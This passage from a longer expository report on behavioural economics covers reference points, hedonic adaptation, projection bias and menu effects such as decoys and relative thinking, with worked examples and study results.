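for the lower deductible. To pay $100 she would need a λ of about 4.2, which an observer would see as weighing losses 2.6 times as heavily as gains. That is on the high side of the estimates from gambles.

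Misweighted probabilities could explain the gap. The formula that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 gives a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 11%. Deductible choices cannot show which explanation is right, and neither can other gambles that people commit to in advance. But they show that people are cautious about moderate sums outside the laboratory, and spend their own money on that caution every year. These choices also fit DellaVigna's remark about firms, since the insurer collects $100 for cover that costs it less than $25.

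### Looking for work before and after a benefit cut

DellaVigna, Attila Lindner, Balázs Reizer and Johannes Schmieder (2017) studied a slower kind of adjustment. In their model, an unemployed worker compares her income with her recent income. Just after she loses her job, her income is far below that level, so she looks hard for work. She eases off as she gets used to the lower income. When a cut in benefits approaches, she searches harder again, and she continues for a while after the cut until she is used to the new level.

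Under the standard account, a job seeker also searches harder as a benefit cut approaches, because unemployment is about to become more costly. Once the cut has happened and no more are due, her effort should stay level. The share of unemployed people who find work each month still falls over time, because those who find work most easily leave first. The two theories can therefore be hard to tell apart in ordinary data.

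A 2005 change to unemployment benefits in Hungary helps to distinguish reference-dependent job search from the standard forward-looking model. Before the change, a worker received a constant benefit for 270 days and then a lower, flat assistance payment. Afterwards, the benefit was higher for the first 90 days and lower for the next 180, with about the same total. Both groups received the same assistance after day 270, so a forward-looking person should then search equally hard under either system. But people under the old system had just suffered a larger fall in income, and for some months they left unemployment at a higher rate. People under the new system left at a higher rate around day 90, when their own benefit was cut.

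DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted both models, allowing for differences between workers. The reference-dependent model fitted substantially better than most versions of the standard one. This evidence is not conclusive, because a standard model with enough different types of worker can reproduce much of the pattern, and the reference-dependent model had to assume that workers were very impatient. Still, the timing of workers' response to the reform is hard to explain without some influence of past income.

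Their estimates imply that the reference point takes several months to adjust, compared with a few hours for Thakral and Tô's taxi drivers. Uri Simonsohn and George Loewenstein found that when households move to another city, what they are willing to pay for housing at first depends on their experience in the old city, and that those who move again within a year undo the effect. The drivers may adjust faster because they make the same decision many times a day, while the others make theirs rarely. Nobody has a rule that predicts the speed, so an economist who wants to predict how long a pay cut will hurt has to measure it each time.

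## Surveys of well-being and the evidence for adaptation

Researchers can learn how long a pay cut hurts by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives before the cut and every year after it. If satisfaction depends on the gap between a person's circumstances and a reference level, and that level moves towards whatever she now has, the effect of any lasting change should fade. Psychologists call this process adaptation. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people live on a "hedonic treadmill", on which changes in circumstances make no difference to happiness in the long run. Later surveys support the weaker claim that people adapt to some changes within a few years and to others hardly at all.

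### A level that follows experience

The idea comes from research on perception. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus, such as the heaviness of a weight, against an adaptation level, meaning the level that produces no response. He took it to be the average of the levels they had met before. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, reviewed attempts to extend this to pleasure and pain. They point out that a plain average gives a dinner eaten last year as much influence as one eaten last week. A widely used version puts more weight on recent experience:

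ALₜ = kXₜ₋₁ + (1 − k)ALₜ₋₁, with uₜ = f(Xₜ − ALₜ).

X is the level of the stimulus, AL is the adaptation level, u is how the person feels, and k is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1. Suppose an encyclopedia salesman is used to selling three sets a day, k is one half, and u is X minus AL.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
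| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A salesman sells five sets on both Tuesday and Friday, but Friday feels like a bad day and Tuesday a good one because he sold twelve on Wednesday. As he keeps selling five a day, his disappointment halves each day. Thakral and Tô's rule for how taxi drivers' targets move has the same form.

Taken literally, the formula implies that any steady level of anything ends up feeling neutral, which is too strong, since an average pizza still tastes good. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant for how pleasant or unpleasant an average experience is. Other cases are harder to fit to the formula. Memoirs by Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 suggest that they felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing what they had with what they had once owned. Prisoners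 mostly adjust to prison after a difficult start, but many find it harder to bear again near the end of their sentence, presumably because they have begun to compare it with freedom. Their reference point then looks more like an expectation, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, than an average of past experience. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have likened adaptation in happiness too closely to adaptation in the senses, although value signals in the brain do adjust to recent experience, as the next section describes.

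Adaptation can change what a person would choose as well as how she feels. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a new prisoner who might move from a seven-foot cell to a nine-foot one. Under the value function from the start of the report, a gain of x is worth √x and a loss of x is worth −2√x. If freedom counts as a hundred-foot cell and is still his reference point, the small cell is worth −19.3 and the larger one −19.1, so he would hardly bother to ask for the move. Once seven feet becomes his reference point, the larger cell is worth +1.4, and the extra two feet matter about seven times as much. Desensitisation, a general blunting of feeling, would instead make him care less about the move. In both cases his reported happiness would drift back towards normal, so we cannot predict from a happiness survey alone whether he will ask for the larger cell.

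### Twenty-two lottery winners

The most famous evidence for adaptation comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared interviews with 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois lottery, 22 controls from the same areas, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in a series of everyday events. The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96 on a five-point scale, just above the middle, although less than a year had passed since their accidents.

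The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls, although many later writers took the findings to mean that people get used to almost anything. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) puts the difference in happiness at more than three quarters of a standard deviation, so the average control was happier than about 78% of the victims.

The result for the winners is imprecise. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) recalculated it as an effect per $100,000 won. At the average prize of about $1.2 million in 2011 prices, this implies that the winners' happiness was about 0.17 standard deviations above the controls', with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 below to 0.7 above. The study was too small to distinguish between no effect and an increase in happiness almost as large as the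 decrease from paralysis.

Nobody knew how happy these people had been beforehand, either. Buyers of lottery tickets may differ from people picked out of a telephone book, and people who take up dangerous sports may have been unusually cheerful before their accidents.

### Following the same people for years

Panel studies get round this by interviewing the same people every year, whatever happens to them. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) uses 20 years of a German panel, with about 130,000 yearly answers to a question about satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10. It compares each person's answers in the first year after an event, the second year and so on with that person's answers at other times. Lucas, one of the paper's co-authors, also reports results from the same panel and a British one, using different statistical methods, and some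 of his findings differ.

| Event | Clark and colleagues | Lucas |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Rise peaks around the wedding, then fades completely | Rise fades within a couple of years |
| Death of a spouse | Largest fall of all, mostly gone after two years | Within 0.15 points of the old level, after about seven years |
| Divorce | Fall fades completely | Lasting fall |
| Unemployment | Little sign of fading | Lasting fall |
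| Severe disability | Not studied | Fall of more than a standard deviation, with no recovery |

Unemployment is the clearest case of a reaction that persists. Compared with men outside the labour force, men scored 0.76 points lower in their first year of unemployment, 0.78 lower in their second, and 0.52 lower after five years or more. Women lost about half a point in the first year, but too few stayed unemployed long enough to show what happened later. This persistence seems to conflict with the behaviour of the Hungarian job seekers, whose reference point for income appeared to adjust within months. But Clark and colleagues held household income constant, so their figures measure the effect of unemployment apart from lost income. People may get used to spending less and still mind having no job.

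The disagreement about divorce probably comes partly from the choice of baseline. Clark and colleagues compared the years after a divorce with all of a person's other years in the panel, including the last years of the marriage, which were often bad. Men's satisfaction was already lower four years before the divorce. A low baseline makes recovery look more complete, so Lucas's finding of a lasting fall seems safer for judging whether divorced people return to where they were before the trouble began. Clark and colleagues also note that they cannot reject complete adaptation, which is weaker than showing it, and their sample contains only 123 widowers.

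Averages also hide how differently people react. On average, marriage changed satisfaction very little in the long run. But Lucas calculates that about 30% of those who married had lasting changes of between half a point and a full point, some up and some down, and another 32% had changes of more than a point. The psychology blog Replication Index (2026) similarly objects that Helson's theory cannot explain couples who live together happily for 50 years. Some marriages are better than others, and some people may adapt faster.

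### Money handed out by chance

Lotteries assign winnings at random, which panel surveys cannot do with the events they study. In 2016, Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and received 3,362 replies. They compared only players among whom chance alone had determined how much each won. The invitation did not mention lotteries, because people may answer differently if they know a survey is about their win. In a study that Lucas cites, patients with Parkinson's disease reported lower satisfaction when the instructions presented the survey as being about Parkinson's.

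Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations. The estimates for happiness and mental health were 0.016 and 0.013, small enough to be due to chance. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is only about $6,000 a year, and the effect on life satisfaction is about as large as the difference between Swedes whose incomes differ by that much.

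The effect did not fade, and was 0.058 standard deviations among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. Winners had mostly spent the money slowly and cut their working hours only a little, so they stayed better off for a long time. This rules out complete adaptation to wealth, at least in how people judge their lives, but partial adaptation remains possible because nobody surveyed the winners during the first five years, when the effect may have been larger. Early and late winners may also differ in other ways, because the years in which people won were not random.

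The Swedish study also shows the danger of small samples. An earlier British study had implied that winning $100,000 raises mental health by almost three standard deviations, which is not credible. The British sample had 137 winners with an average prize of under $9,000, so only an enormous estimate could have reached statistical significance.

### Feeling the same or answering differently

Suppose a paralysed man and an able-bodied man both rate their happiness at 80 out of 100. They may be equally happy, or the paralysed man may be comparing himself with other paralysed people or with the weeks after his accident, or he may now need less joy to call it an 80. Frederick and Loewenstein call this kind of shift in how people use the scale scale norming, and it makes people seem to adapt more than they do. Panel studies, which compare people's answers with their own earlier ones, remove only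 part of the problem. They correct for a lasting habit of giving high or low scores, but not for changes the event itself caused in how people use the scale.

Some researchers have tried measures that do not depend on words. In one experiment, injured veterans held a finger in hot water. Those with severe past injuries waited 10.1 seconds before calling it painful, against 4.7 seconds for those with lighter injuries. The two groups could have meant different things by "painful", but the severely injured also kept the finger in the water for 58 seconds instead of 27, so they probably did feel less pain. Frederick and Loewenstein find this compelling but not conclusive, since the severely injured may have felt they ought to put up with more pain. Bodily measures sometimes suggest that adaptation is less complete than it appears in questionnaires. In crowded prisons, inmates' blood pressure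 was higher although their reported anxiety was not.

Another design defines the scale more precisely. People who are not on dialysis predict that life on it would be worth 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56. If this gap arose only because the two groups used the numbers differently, a more precise scale should narrow it. Jonathan Baron and colleagues found that it widened the gap. Survey researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same imaginary lives to learn how each person uses the numbers, but this works only if people apply the same standards to strangers as to themselves.

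Open-ended questions avoid rating scales altogether. Four months after a new highway opened, interviewers asked nearby residents what they disliked about the neighbourhood, and fewer than a third mentioned the noise. In a separate group asked after 16 months, more than half did. Residents had become more annoyed with time, or at least more willing to complain, and noise is now the best-known exception to adaptation.

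If people recalibrated the well-being scale after every upheaval, their reports should return to normal each time, but in the panel results the reports of disabled and unemployed people do not. This recalibration, called scale norming, could still be stronger for some events than for others, so it may account for some of the recovery after bereavement.

### Predicting one's own tastes

Non-patients' gloomy guesses about dialysis suggest that people do not foresee how much they will adapt. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, treat this as one case of a general error. People know the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, mood or what the person is used to. Someone now in state s′ who tries to predict her utility in a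 future state s arrives at

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If α is 1, she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose a tent will last 50 days and be worth an average of $2 a day to a shopper, or $100 in all. If it costs $120, she should not buy it. But if she shops on a glorious day, when using the tent would be worth $4, and α is 0.4, she expects each future day to be worth 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $4 = $2.80. She therefore values the tent at $140 and buys it. On a dull day, when using it would be worth nothing, she would value it at $60. If she had only one chance to buy, she would be as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But shoppers usually have many chances, and returning a product is harder than buying it, so Loewenstein and colleagues predict that people will on average buy too many durable goods.

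The cleanest evidence comes from changes so ordinary that people should understand them well. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack they would receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Will be hungry when the snack comes | Will be full when the snack comes |
|---|---|---|
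| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Workers only partly took their future hunger into account. If the choices of people whose hunger would be the same next week show true tastes when hungry and when full, then the choices of hungry people who expected to be full were 31% of the way from their future taste to their present one. For full people who expected to be hungry, the figure was 42%. These percentages only roughly approximate α, because they are calculated from shares of people rather than utilities. Scale norming cannot explain the pattern, because nobody rated anything.

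People make a similar error about ownership. In a mug experiment, owners asked for $6.37 on average and buyers offered $1.85. When the experimenters paid them for accurate guesses, owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Each group's guess was too close to its own price, by a little under half the gap between the two prices. People also mispredict their own prices. In another study, people who imagined owning a mug named a lower selling price than they asked for once they had it. Loewenstein and colleagues' 2002 version of the paper adds that projection bias magnifies the endowment effect, because owners do not foresee that they would soon get used to being without the mug, and so ask too much for it.

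The evidence on major life changes is less clear-cut but supports the same conclusion. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year ahead. Compared with what they later reported, those who received a kidney had overestimated it and those who did not had underestimated it. Prompting non-patients to think about adaptation can bring their predictions closer to what patients report. Noise is again an exception, because people expect to get used to it but become more irritated.

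Projection bias also affects saving. Suppose a woman has $120,000 to spend over two years. In the first year, her utility is the square root of what she spends. In the second, it is the square root of whatever she spends above the first year's level, which she has got used to. If she foresaw this, she would spend $20,000 and then $100,000. With α at one half, she spends about $30,000 in the first year. With α at 1, she spends $60,000 each year and gets no utility from the second. Real habits are weaker than this. The model predicts that, over longer periods, people revise their spending upwards as they grow used to more, so they save less than they planned and may work longer to pay for it. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that weak self-control also explains why people undersave. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since a warning about habits might help someone who mispredicts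 her tastes but not someone who already knows and spends anyway.

### The utility that guides choice and the utility people feel

Kahneman and Thaler distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in someone's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it comes. Standard economics infers decision utility from choices and mostly ignores experienced utility. The two differ for the tent buyer, whose choice implies that the tent is worth at least $120, although she will get $100 worth of use from it. Once the two are separated, researchers can test whether people choose what they will enjoy.

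It is risky to treat every gap between people's choices and their reported well-being as a mistake. In the German panel, parents of children aged two or three were less satisfied than they had been before the birth, but few of them would call having children an error. Swedish lottery winners judged their lives to be better without clearly feeling happier from week to week. People want things other than pleasant feelings. A paralysed man who is as cheerful as he was before his accident would presumably still pay a great deal to walk, and a survey of how he feels would not measure that preference.

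For the same reason, adaptation does not by itself refute stable preferences. The function u(c, s) can stay fixed while s moves, much as Stigler and Becker's music lover keeps the same tastes while her skill at listening grows. An observer who knows s and the rule by which it changes can predict her choices. This is the milder critique again, with the adaptation level as the reference point. Complete adaptation to everything would be more disturbing, because every unchanging life would eventually feel the same and experienced utility could not rank them. The findings on unemployment, disability and lottery prizes are evidence against complete adaptation. They fit Kőszegi and Rabin's view that the level of an outcome matters as well as the change, though a reference point that moves very slowly would produce the same survey answers.

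Projection bias is a bigger problem for inferring wants from choices. The tent buyer's true tastes are the same on sunny and dull days, because the tent's 50 days of use are worth $100 to her whatever the weather when she buys it. Yet she would pay $120 on a sunny day and refuse to pay $70 on a dull one. An observer who saw both choices would think her preferences were inconsistent, and one who saw only the sunny purchase would overestimate how much she wants a tent. Knowing the weather would help only if the observer could also estimate α, which may differ between hunger and habit and from one person to another.

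## Experiments in which the other options change the choice

An observer who knows that the sun was out can partly allow for it when working out how much a shopper wanted a tent. The observer should not need to allow for the other tents on the shelf. A shopper with a fixed ranking takes whichever available option she ranks highest. Adding an option may lead her to choose the new one, but it cannot move her from one old option to another.

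The same logic limits what a crowd can do. People may rank the options differently, and each person's ranking may even vary from day to day, provided the variation does not depend on what is on offer. Anyone who picks the dearer beer from a set of three ranks it above both of the others, so she would also have picked it from a set of two. The dearer beer's share therefore cannot rise when a third beer arrives. Researchers call this condition regularity and write it as

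Pr(x; A) ≥ Pr(x; B) whenever B contains everything in A,

where Pr(x; A) is the chance that someone chooses x from the set A. As late as 1977, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce called it the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

### A third option that hardly anyone takes

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed that adding an option can change which of the others people choose. Their 153 business students chose between cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, films and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. In one beer problem, a six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third, at $1.80 with a rating of 40. Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, because the first costs the same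 and is better. But the third is not plainly worse than the $2.60 beer, which costs more. An option like the third beer is called a decoy, and the option that beats it outright is called the target.

Decoys changed what people chose, although only 2% of choices went to a decoy. Car A's share was 44% among students who saw two cars and 66% among those who also saw a decoy meant to favour it. Across all the products and decoys, the favoured option gained about 9 percentage points on average, so at least 9% of choices cannot have come from a ranking that stays the same whatever other options are available. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because they remembered their earlier answers.

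Some violations of regularity are harmless because the person is following a stable rule that refers to the menu. For example, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish will order the $30 steak only if the menu also has a $40 lobster. The decoy effect is more troubling because it appeared in most of the product categories and no such rule explains it.

The cause of this effect is less clear. The decoy with a rating of 40 stretches the range of quality on offer from 20 points to 30, which may make the cheap beer's 20-point shortfall look smaller. To test this, Huber and colleagues also used decoys that stretched the range further, such as a beer with a rating of 30. Both kinds raised the target's share by 13 points, but the more extreme decoys should have raised it more if stretching the range were the whole cause. People may also choose the target because it is easy to see that it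 is better than the decoy, which saves them from making the harder comparison with the other beer.

### Where the effect disappears

Nearly all the experiments that followed again used numbers to describe every attribute. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested whether decoys work when people can see or taste the options. They ran 19 studies with options such as real drinks, film posters, and photographs of hotel rooms and fruit, and found no decoy effect in any of them. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a watered-down grape. The watered-down version seemed to put people off the normal grape, whose share fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop could be due to chance.

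They then kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one attribute. In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with a 28% chance of $30 as the decoy. In another, the choice was between televisions at $503 and $350, with a $339 set that had a much worse picture as the decoy.

| Target | Presentation | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
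| 28% chance of $33 | odds as a number | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | odds as a shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |

The drop in the last row did not recur when they repeated the study with about 4,000 web users, but the contrast between ratings and photographs did. Earlier reports of decoy effects with more realistic options also failed to replicate. In one of these, MBA students chose between magazine subscriptions, with about 30 students in each group. Adding a pointless print-only offer raised the share taking the print-and-web bundle from 43% to 72%. When Frederick and colleagues asked 256 picnickers, the share was 26% without the print-only offer and 23% with it.

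They conclude that the effect has little practical significance. That may go too far, since people often choose flights, phone contracts and insurance from tables of numbers. But the evidence that numerals matter is strong, and fits the idea that people need numbers to see that one option scores 20 points higher than another but costs 80 cents more.

### Five dollars off

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 jacket-and-calculator problem, which has no decoy, people imagined buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15. They were told that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, was selling the calculator for $10, and 68% said they would make the trip. When the calculator cost $125 and the jacket $15, and the other branch was selling the calculator for $120, only 29% said they would go. Both groups would spend $140 and could save $5 by driving for 20 minutes, so anyone who cares only about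 final money and time should give the same answer in both versions.

Richard Thaler had predicted something similar in 1980, and *Relative thinking in consumer choice between differentiated goods and services* (2011) reports that several later experiments supported his prediction. Diminishing sensitivity can explain the result. If a shopper judges the calculator's price by itself, starting from zero, the step from $10 to $15 feels larger than the step from $120 to $125. This explanation assumes narrow bracketing but does not depend on the other options.

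Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2021), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, offer an explanation that also covers decoys. They assume that a given difference in an attribute counts for less when the options being considered differ widely in that attribute.

### Weights that fall as the range grows

A person chooses from the set C the option c with the highest value of

w(Δ₁)u₁(c₁) + w(Δ₂)u₂(c₂) + … + w(Δ_K)u_K(c_K).

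Each u is the consumption utility from one attribute, such as price or quality. Δ is the range of that utility, the highest value in C minus the lowest, and w is the weight. If w were constant, this would be the standard account. Bushong and colleagues assume that w(Δ) falls as Δ rises, but slowly enough that Δ × w(Δ) still rises. Someone who likes apples better than oranges will therefore still choose the apple.

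They illustrate this with a woman who is choosing a job and values a day off at $1,000.

| | Salary | Days off |
|---|---|---|
| Job X | $100,000 | 199 |
| Job Y | $110,000 | 189 |
| Job Z | $120,000 | 119 |

When only X and Y are available, both attributes have a range of $10,000, so their weights are equal and she is indifferent. Adding Z doubles the range in salary to $20,000 but raises the range in days off to 80 days, worth $80,000. Suppose w(Δ) = 1/√Δ, with Δ in thousands of dollars. Then salary has a weight of 0.224 and days off a weight of 0.112. Job Y's extra $10,000 counts for 2.24, and the ten days she would give up for it count for 1.12, so she now prefers Y to X. She does not want Z, because she would have to give up 70 more days for another $10,000.

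The same weights produce the calculator answers if the shopper also considers buying nothing, which makes the range of money equal to the price. If the drive is as bad as losing $1, then on a $15 calculator the $5 saving counts for 5/√15 = 1.29 and the drive for 1, so she goes. On a $125 calculator, the saving counts for 5/√125 = 0.45, so she stays.

To separate the effect of ranges from that of diminishing sensitivity, Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had spent 30 minutes in a shop and found the phone they wanted for $500. They could save $5 by filling in a 15-minute survey. One group imagined that they had expected a price between $490 and $510 and a visit of 5 to 55 minutes, and 58% of them would do the survey. The other group imagined that they had expected $190 to $810 and 15 to 45 minutes, and 44% would. The price was the same for both groups, so diminishing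 sensitivity measured from zero predicts no gap. Using the expected price as the reference point doesn't explain the gap well either. With η = 1, λ = 3 and everything in the stated ranges equally likely, the Kőszegi–Rabin model predicts that the two groups would be almost equally willing to do the survey. The choice was hypothetical, though, and people may have guessed that $5 did not matter in a shop with such varied prices.

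That last possibility is a general worry about range effects. A shopper who does not know what a quality point is worth can reasonably use the spread of ratings on offer as a clue. Bushong and colleagues accept that this happens, but they point to range effects in choices between lotteries and between percentage scores, where people do not need such a clue.

The model also limits what a decoy can do. Suppose that w(Δ) = ½ + ½/(Δ + 1), which falls from 1 towards one half as the range Δ grows. Decoys help a job with $10,000 more pay the most when they keep the range in salary at 10 and stretch the range in days off without limit. The extra salary then counts for 10 × 0.545 = 5.45 and each day off given up counts for one half, so she will never give up more than 10.9 days for the job, compared with 10 without decoys. A firm with a better product can also add its own decoys until a rival's have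 no effect, so Bushong and colleagues suspect that relative thinking changes what firms offer more than what people buy.

### Weights that rise as the range grows

Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl's 2013 model of focusing uses the same formula but assumes the opposite, that w rises with the range. A wide range attracts attention, so people overweight the attribute in which the options differ most. *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who may choose Los Angeles over Chicago for its weather, even if Chicago is slightly better in most other ways and would make her happier.

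The two models make different predictions in the job example. A focuser who sees job Z pays more attention to days off and takes job X. The models also differ on whether an option is more attractive when its advantages are concentrated in one attribute. If one option is better by 2 units in one attribute and 3 in another, and its rival is better by 5 units in a third, relative thinking predicts that people choose the first option, while focusing predicts that they choose the rival. Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues found evidence for focusing's prediction. People agreed to too much overtime when the work was spread over several days and the reward was a single bonus, and their willingness to work was 22% higher than ordinary discounting could explain.

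Both intuitions are plausible, so the sign of the effect has to be determined by experiment. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory. Participants bought more when price rises widened the range of prices, as relative thinking predicts. The average participant would pay about 17% more when a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

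Bushong and colleagues ran a test with paid work, in which people counted symbols in grids. Each person ranked four contracts. Everyone saw two of them, $2.20 for 14 grids and $2.80 for 18. For one group, the other two contracts widened the range of work ($2.80 for 2 grids and $2.20 for 30). For another, they widened the range of pay ($4.50 for 14 grids and $0.50 for 18). Average pay and average work were the same in both groups, so only the ranges differed. Fewer people in the first group should prefer the lighter shared contract if the wide range of work makes four extra grids look trivial, and more should if it draws attention to work.

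Bondi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with about 400 people in each group. They added a version in which each contract also included a translation task and a waiting task, and another in which people got a bonus for ranking the contracts within 30 seconds.

| Share preferring the lighter contract | Wide range of work | Wide range of pay | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushong and colleagues | 54% | 64% | relative thinking |
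| Bondi and colleagues, pay and one task | 48% | 47% | neither |
| The same, with a time limit | 59% | 50% | focusing |
| Bondi and colleagues, pay and three tasks | 43% | 31% | focusing |

Bushong and colleagues had guessed that focusing would dominate when options have many attributes, and the bottom row supports this guess. A person cannot weigh every attribute, so she attends to those that vary most. She may still judge differences within those few attributes in relative terms.

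The evidence is less settled for simple choices. Bondi and colleagues did not reproduce relative thinking with two attributes, and the gap between their result and the earlier one is probably too large to be due to chance. Their tasks were less demanding, and they recruited from a website whose users tend to answer more carefully. The earlier participants also answered faster, in 19 seconds rather than 35, which might suggest that hurry produces relative thinking. But when Bondi and colleagues imposed a time limit, they found focusing, though the evidence that the limit made the difference was borderline. Somerville's result is therefore the best support for relative thinking in choices between a few simple goods, but nobody yet has a rule that predicts which effect will be stronger.

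### Value signals with limited capacity

Some neuroscientists think the range matters because nerve cells have a maximum firing rate, so the same limited band of activity has to represent whatever values are on offer. If salaries run from $108,000 to $113,000, a $5,000 difference can take up the whole band. If they run from $68,000 to $153,000, the same difference takes up only about 6% of the band, and random variation in firing can easily hide it.

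Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher proposed in 2013 that the brain rescales each value by the total on offer, a computation that also occurs in vision:

signal for option i = Vᵢ / (σ + V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ),

where V is an option's value and σ is a constant. Suppose σ is 5 and two snacks are worth 10 and 8. With a third snack worth 2, the signals for the best two differ by 2/25, or 0.080. If the third is worth 7, they differ by 2/30, or 0.067. The better snack still has the stronger signal, but with the same amount of noise the person will more often pick the wrong one. In their experiment, people first stated what they would pay for various snacks and then chose from sets of three. The more attractive the worst snack in the set, the less reliably they chose the better of the other two. Monkeys choosing between amounts of juice behaved similarly. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues later repeated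 the snack experiment and did not find the effect, and Louie, Glimcher and Ryan Webb disputed their conclusion.

Rescaling by the total and weighting by the range make different predictions about a second decoy. A second decoy inside the existing range leaves the ranges unchanged, so under relative thinking the target should keep its lead over the competitor. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, found that the target's lead shrank. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* reports that rescaling by the total fitted the choices in two experiments better than a model based on the range. These results, together with the equal effects of near and far decoys in 1982, make it unlikely that only the highest and lowest values matter.

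Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin (2022) tested the related idea that the brain is most precise about the values it meets most often. Participants chose many times between a sure sum and a gamble, and the experimenters varied which payoffs were common. People's choices responded more sharply to payoffs in the range they had seen often, and people took more risk when large payoffs became more common. In a follow-up task, participants only had to say which of two numbers was larger, and they were faster and more accurate with numbers they had met often. Attitudes to risk cannot affect that task, so at least part of the change in choices must come from how well people perceive the numbers. Like Oprea's riskless copies of gambles, the study suggests that some apparent attitudes to risk are difficulties in working out what the options are worth.

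### What a stable function can absorb

According to the milder critique, relative thinking is just a better utility function, in which the set of options replaces the reference point r. Bushong and colleagues describe how an observer could recover both u and w. When two options differ in only two attributes and the ranges are equal, the weights cancel and the person maximises consumption utility. The observer can infer u from these choices, and then w from choices with unequal ranges.

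The person in this model has stable underlying tastes but no consistent ranking of the options. For example, three options might give her consumption utilities of (2, 2, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4). When she compares them in pairs, she is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third. Yet she strictly prefers the first to the third, because its two small advantages each get more weight than the third option's single large one. An observer who knows the formula can predict these choices, but the choices alone look inconsistent.

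The observer also needs to know which options the person had in mind, and often has to guess. The calculator result requires that she considered buying nothing. A car buyer could in principle buy two cars, and if she considered this, her range of prices would double. In addition, no single w that always rises or always falls can fit Bondi and colleagues' results. It has to change with the number of attributes, and perhaps with how hurried the person is.

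The rescaling models challenge the standard account less than they seem to. In Louie, Khaw and Glimcher's formula, the ranking never changes, and the other options affect only how often people make mistakes. Enough choices from enough different sets would show what a person likes best. In Frydman and Jin's experiments, what people have recently seen also matters, but an observer could record it.

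The difference Frederick and colleagues found between wheels and numerals is much harder to explain. The gambles and the sets were the same in both formats, so a function of the outcomes, the odds and the other options cannot account for it. The stronger critique relies on findings of this kind. The share choosing the 28% chance of $33 was 34% with wheels and no decoy, 35% with wheels and a decoy, and 37% with numerals and a decoy, but only 21% with numerals and no decoy. Their other study of this kind had the same pattern, with 24%, 26% and 28% against 14%. These results cast doubt on the usual reading, which is that people have some true preference between the two gambles and the decoy distorts it. Perhaps the decoy made up for something that people miss when they read odds as numbers, or the agreement among the other three figures may be a coincidence. If it is not, the plain choice between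 two numerical gambles, which economists have used for decades to measure attitudes to risk, gives the misleading answer.

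## Predicting choices and inferring wants, and when the departures matter

In *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, Rabin (2013) proposed a stricter way to account for reference points, expectations and menu effects than writing a separate model for each. Under his method, a new psychological model should include the existing theory as the case in which some parameter takes a particular value, and it should make a prediction wherever the existing theory makes one. Economists can then estimate the parameter to see how far people depart from the standard account. In a companion article, *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics* (2013), he described the aim as greater realism without losing the breadth and precision of standard theory.

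The Kőszegi–Rabin model meets the first requirement exactly. If η is zero, only consumption utility remains. If λ is 1 in the straight-line version, people also choose as the standard account predicts, because the reference point changes the utility of every option by the same amount.

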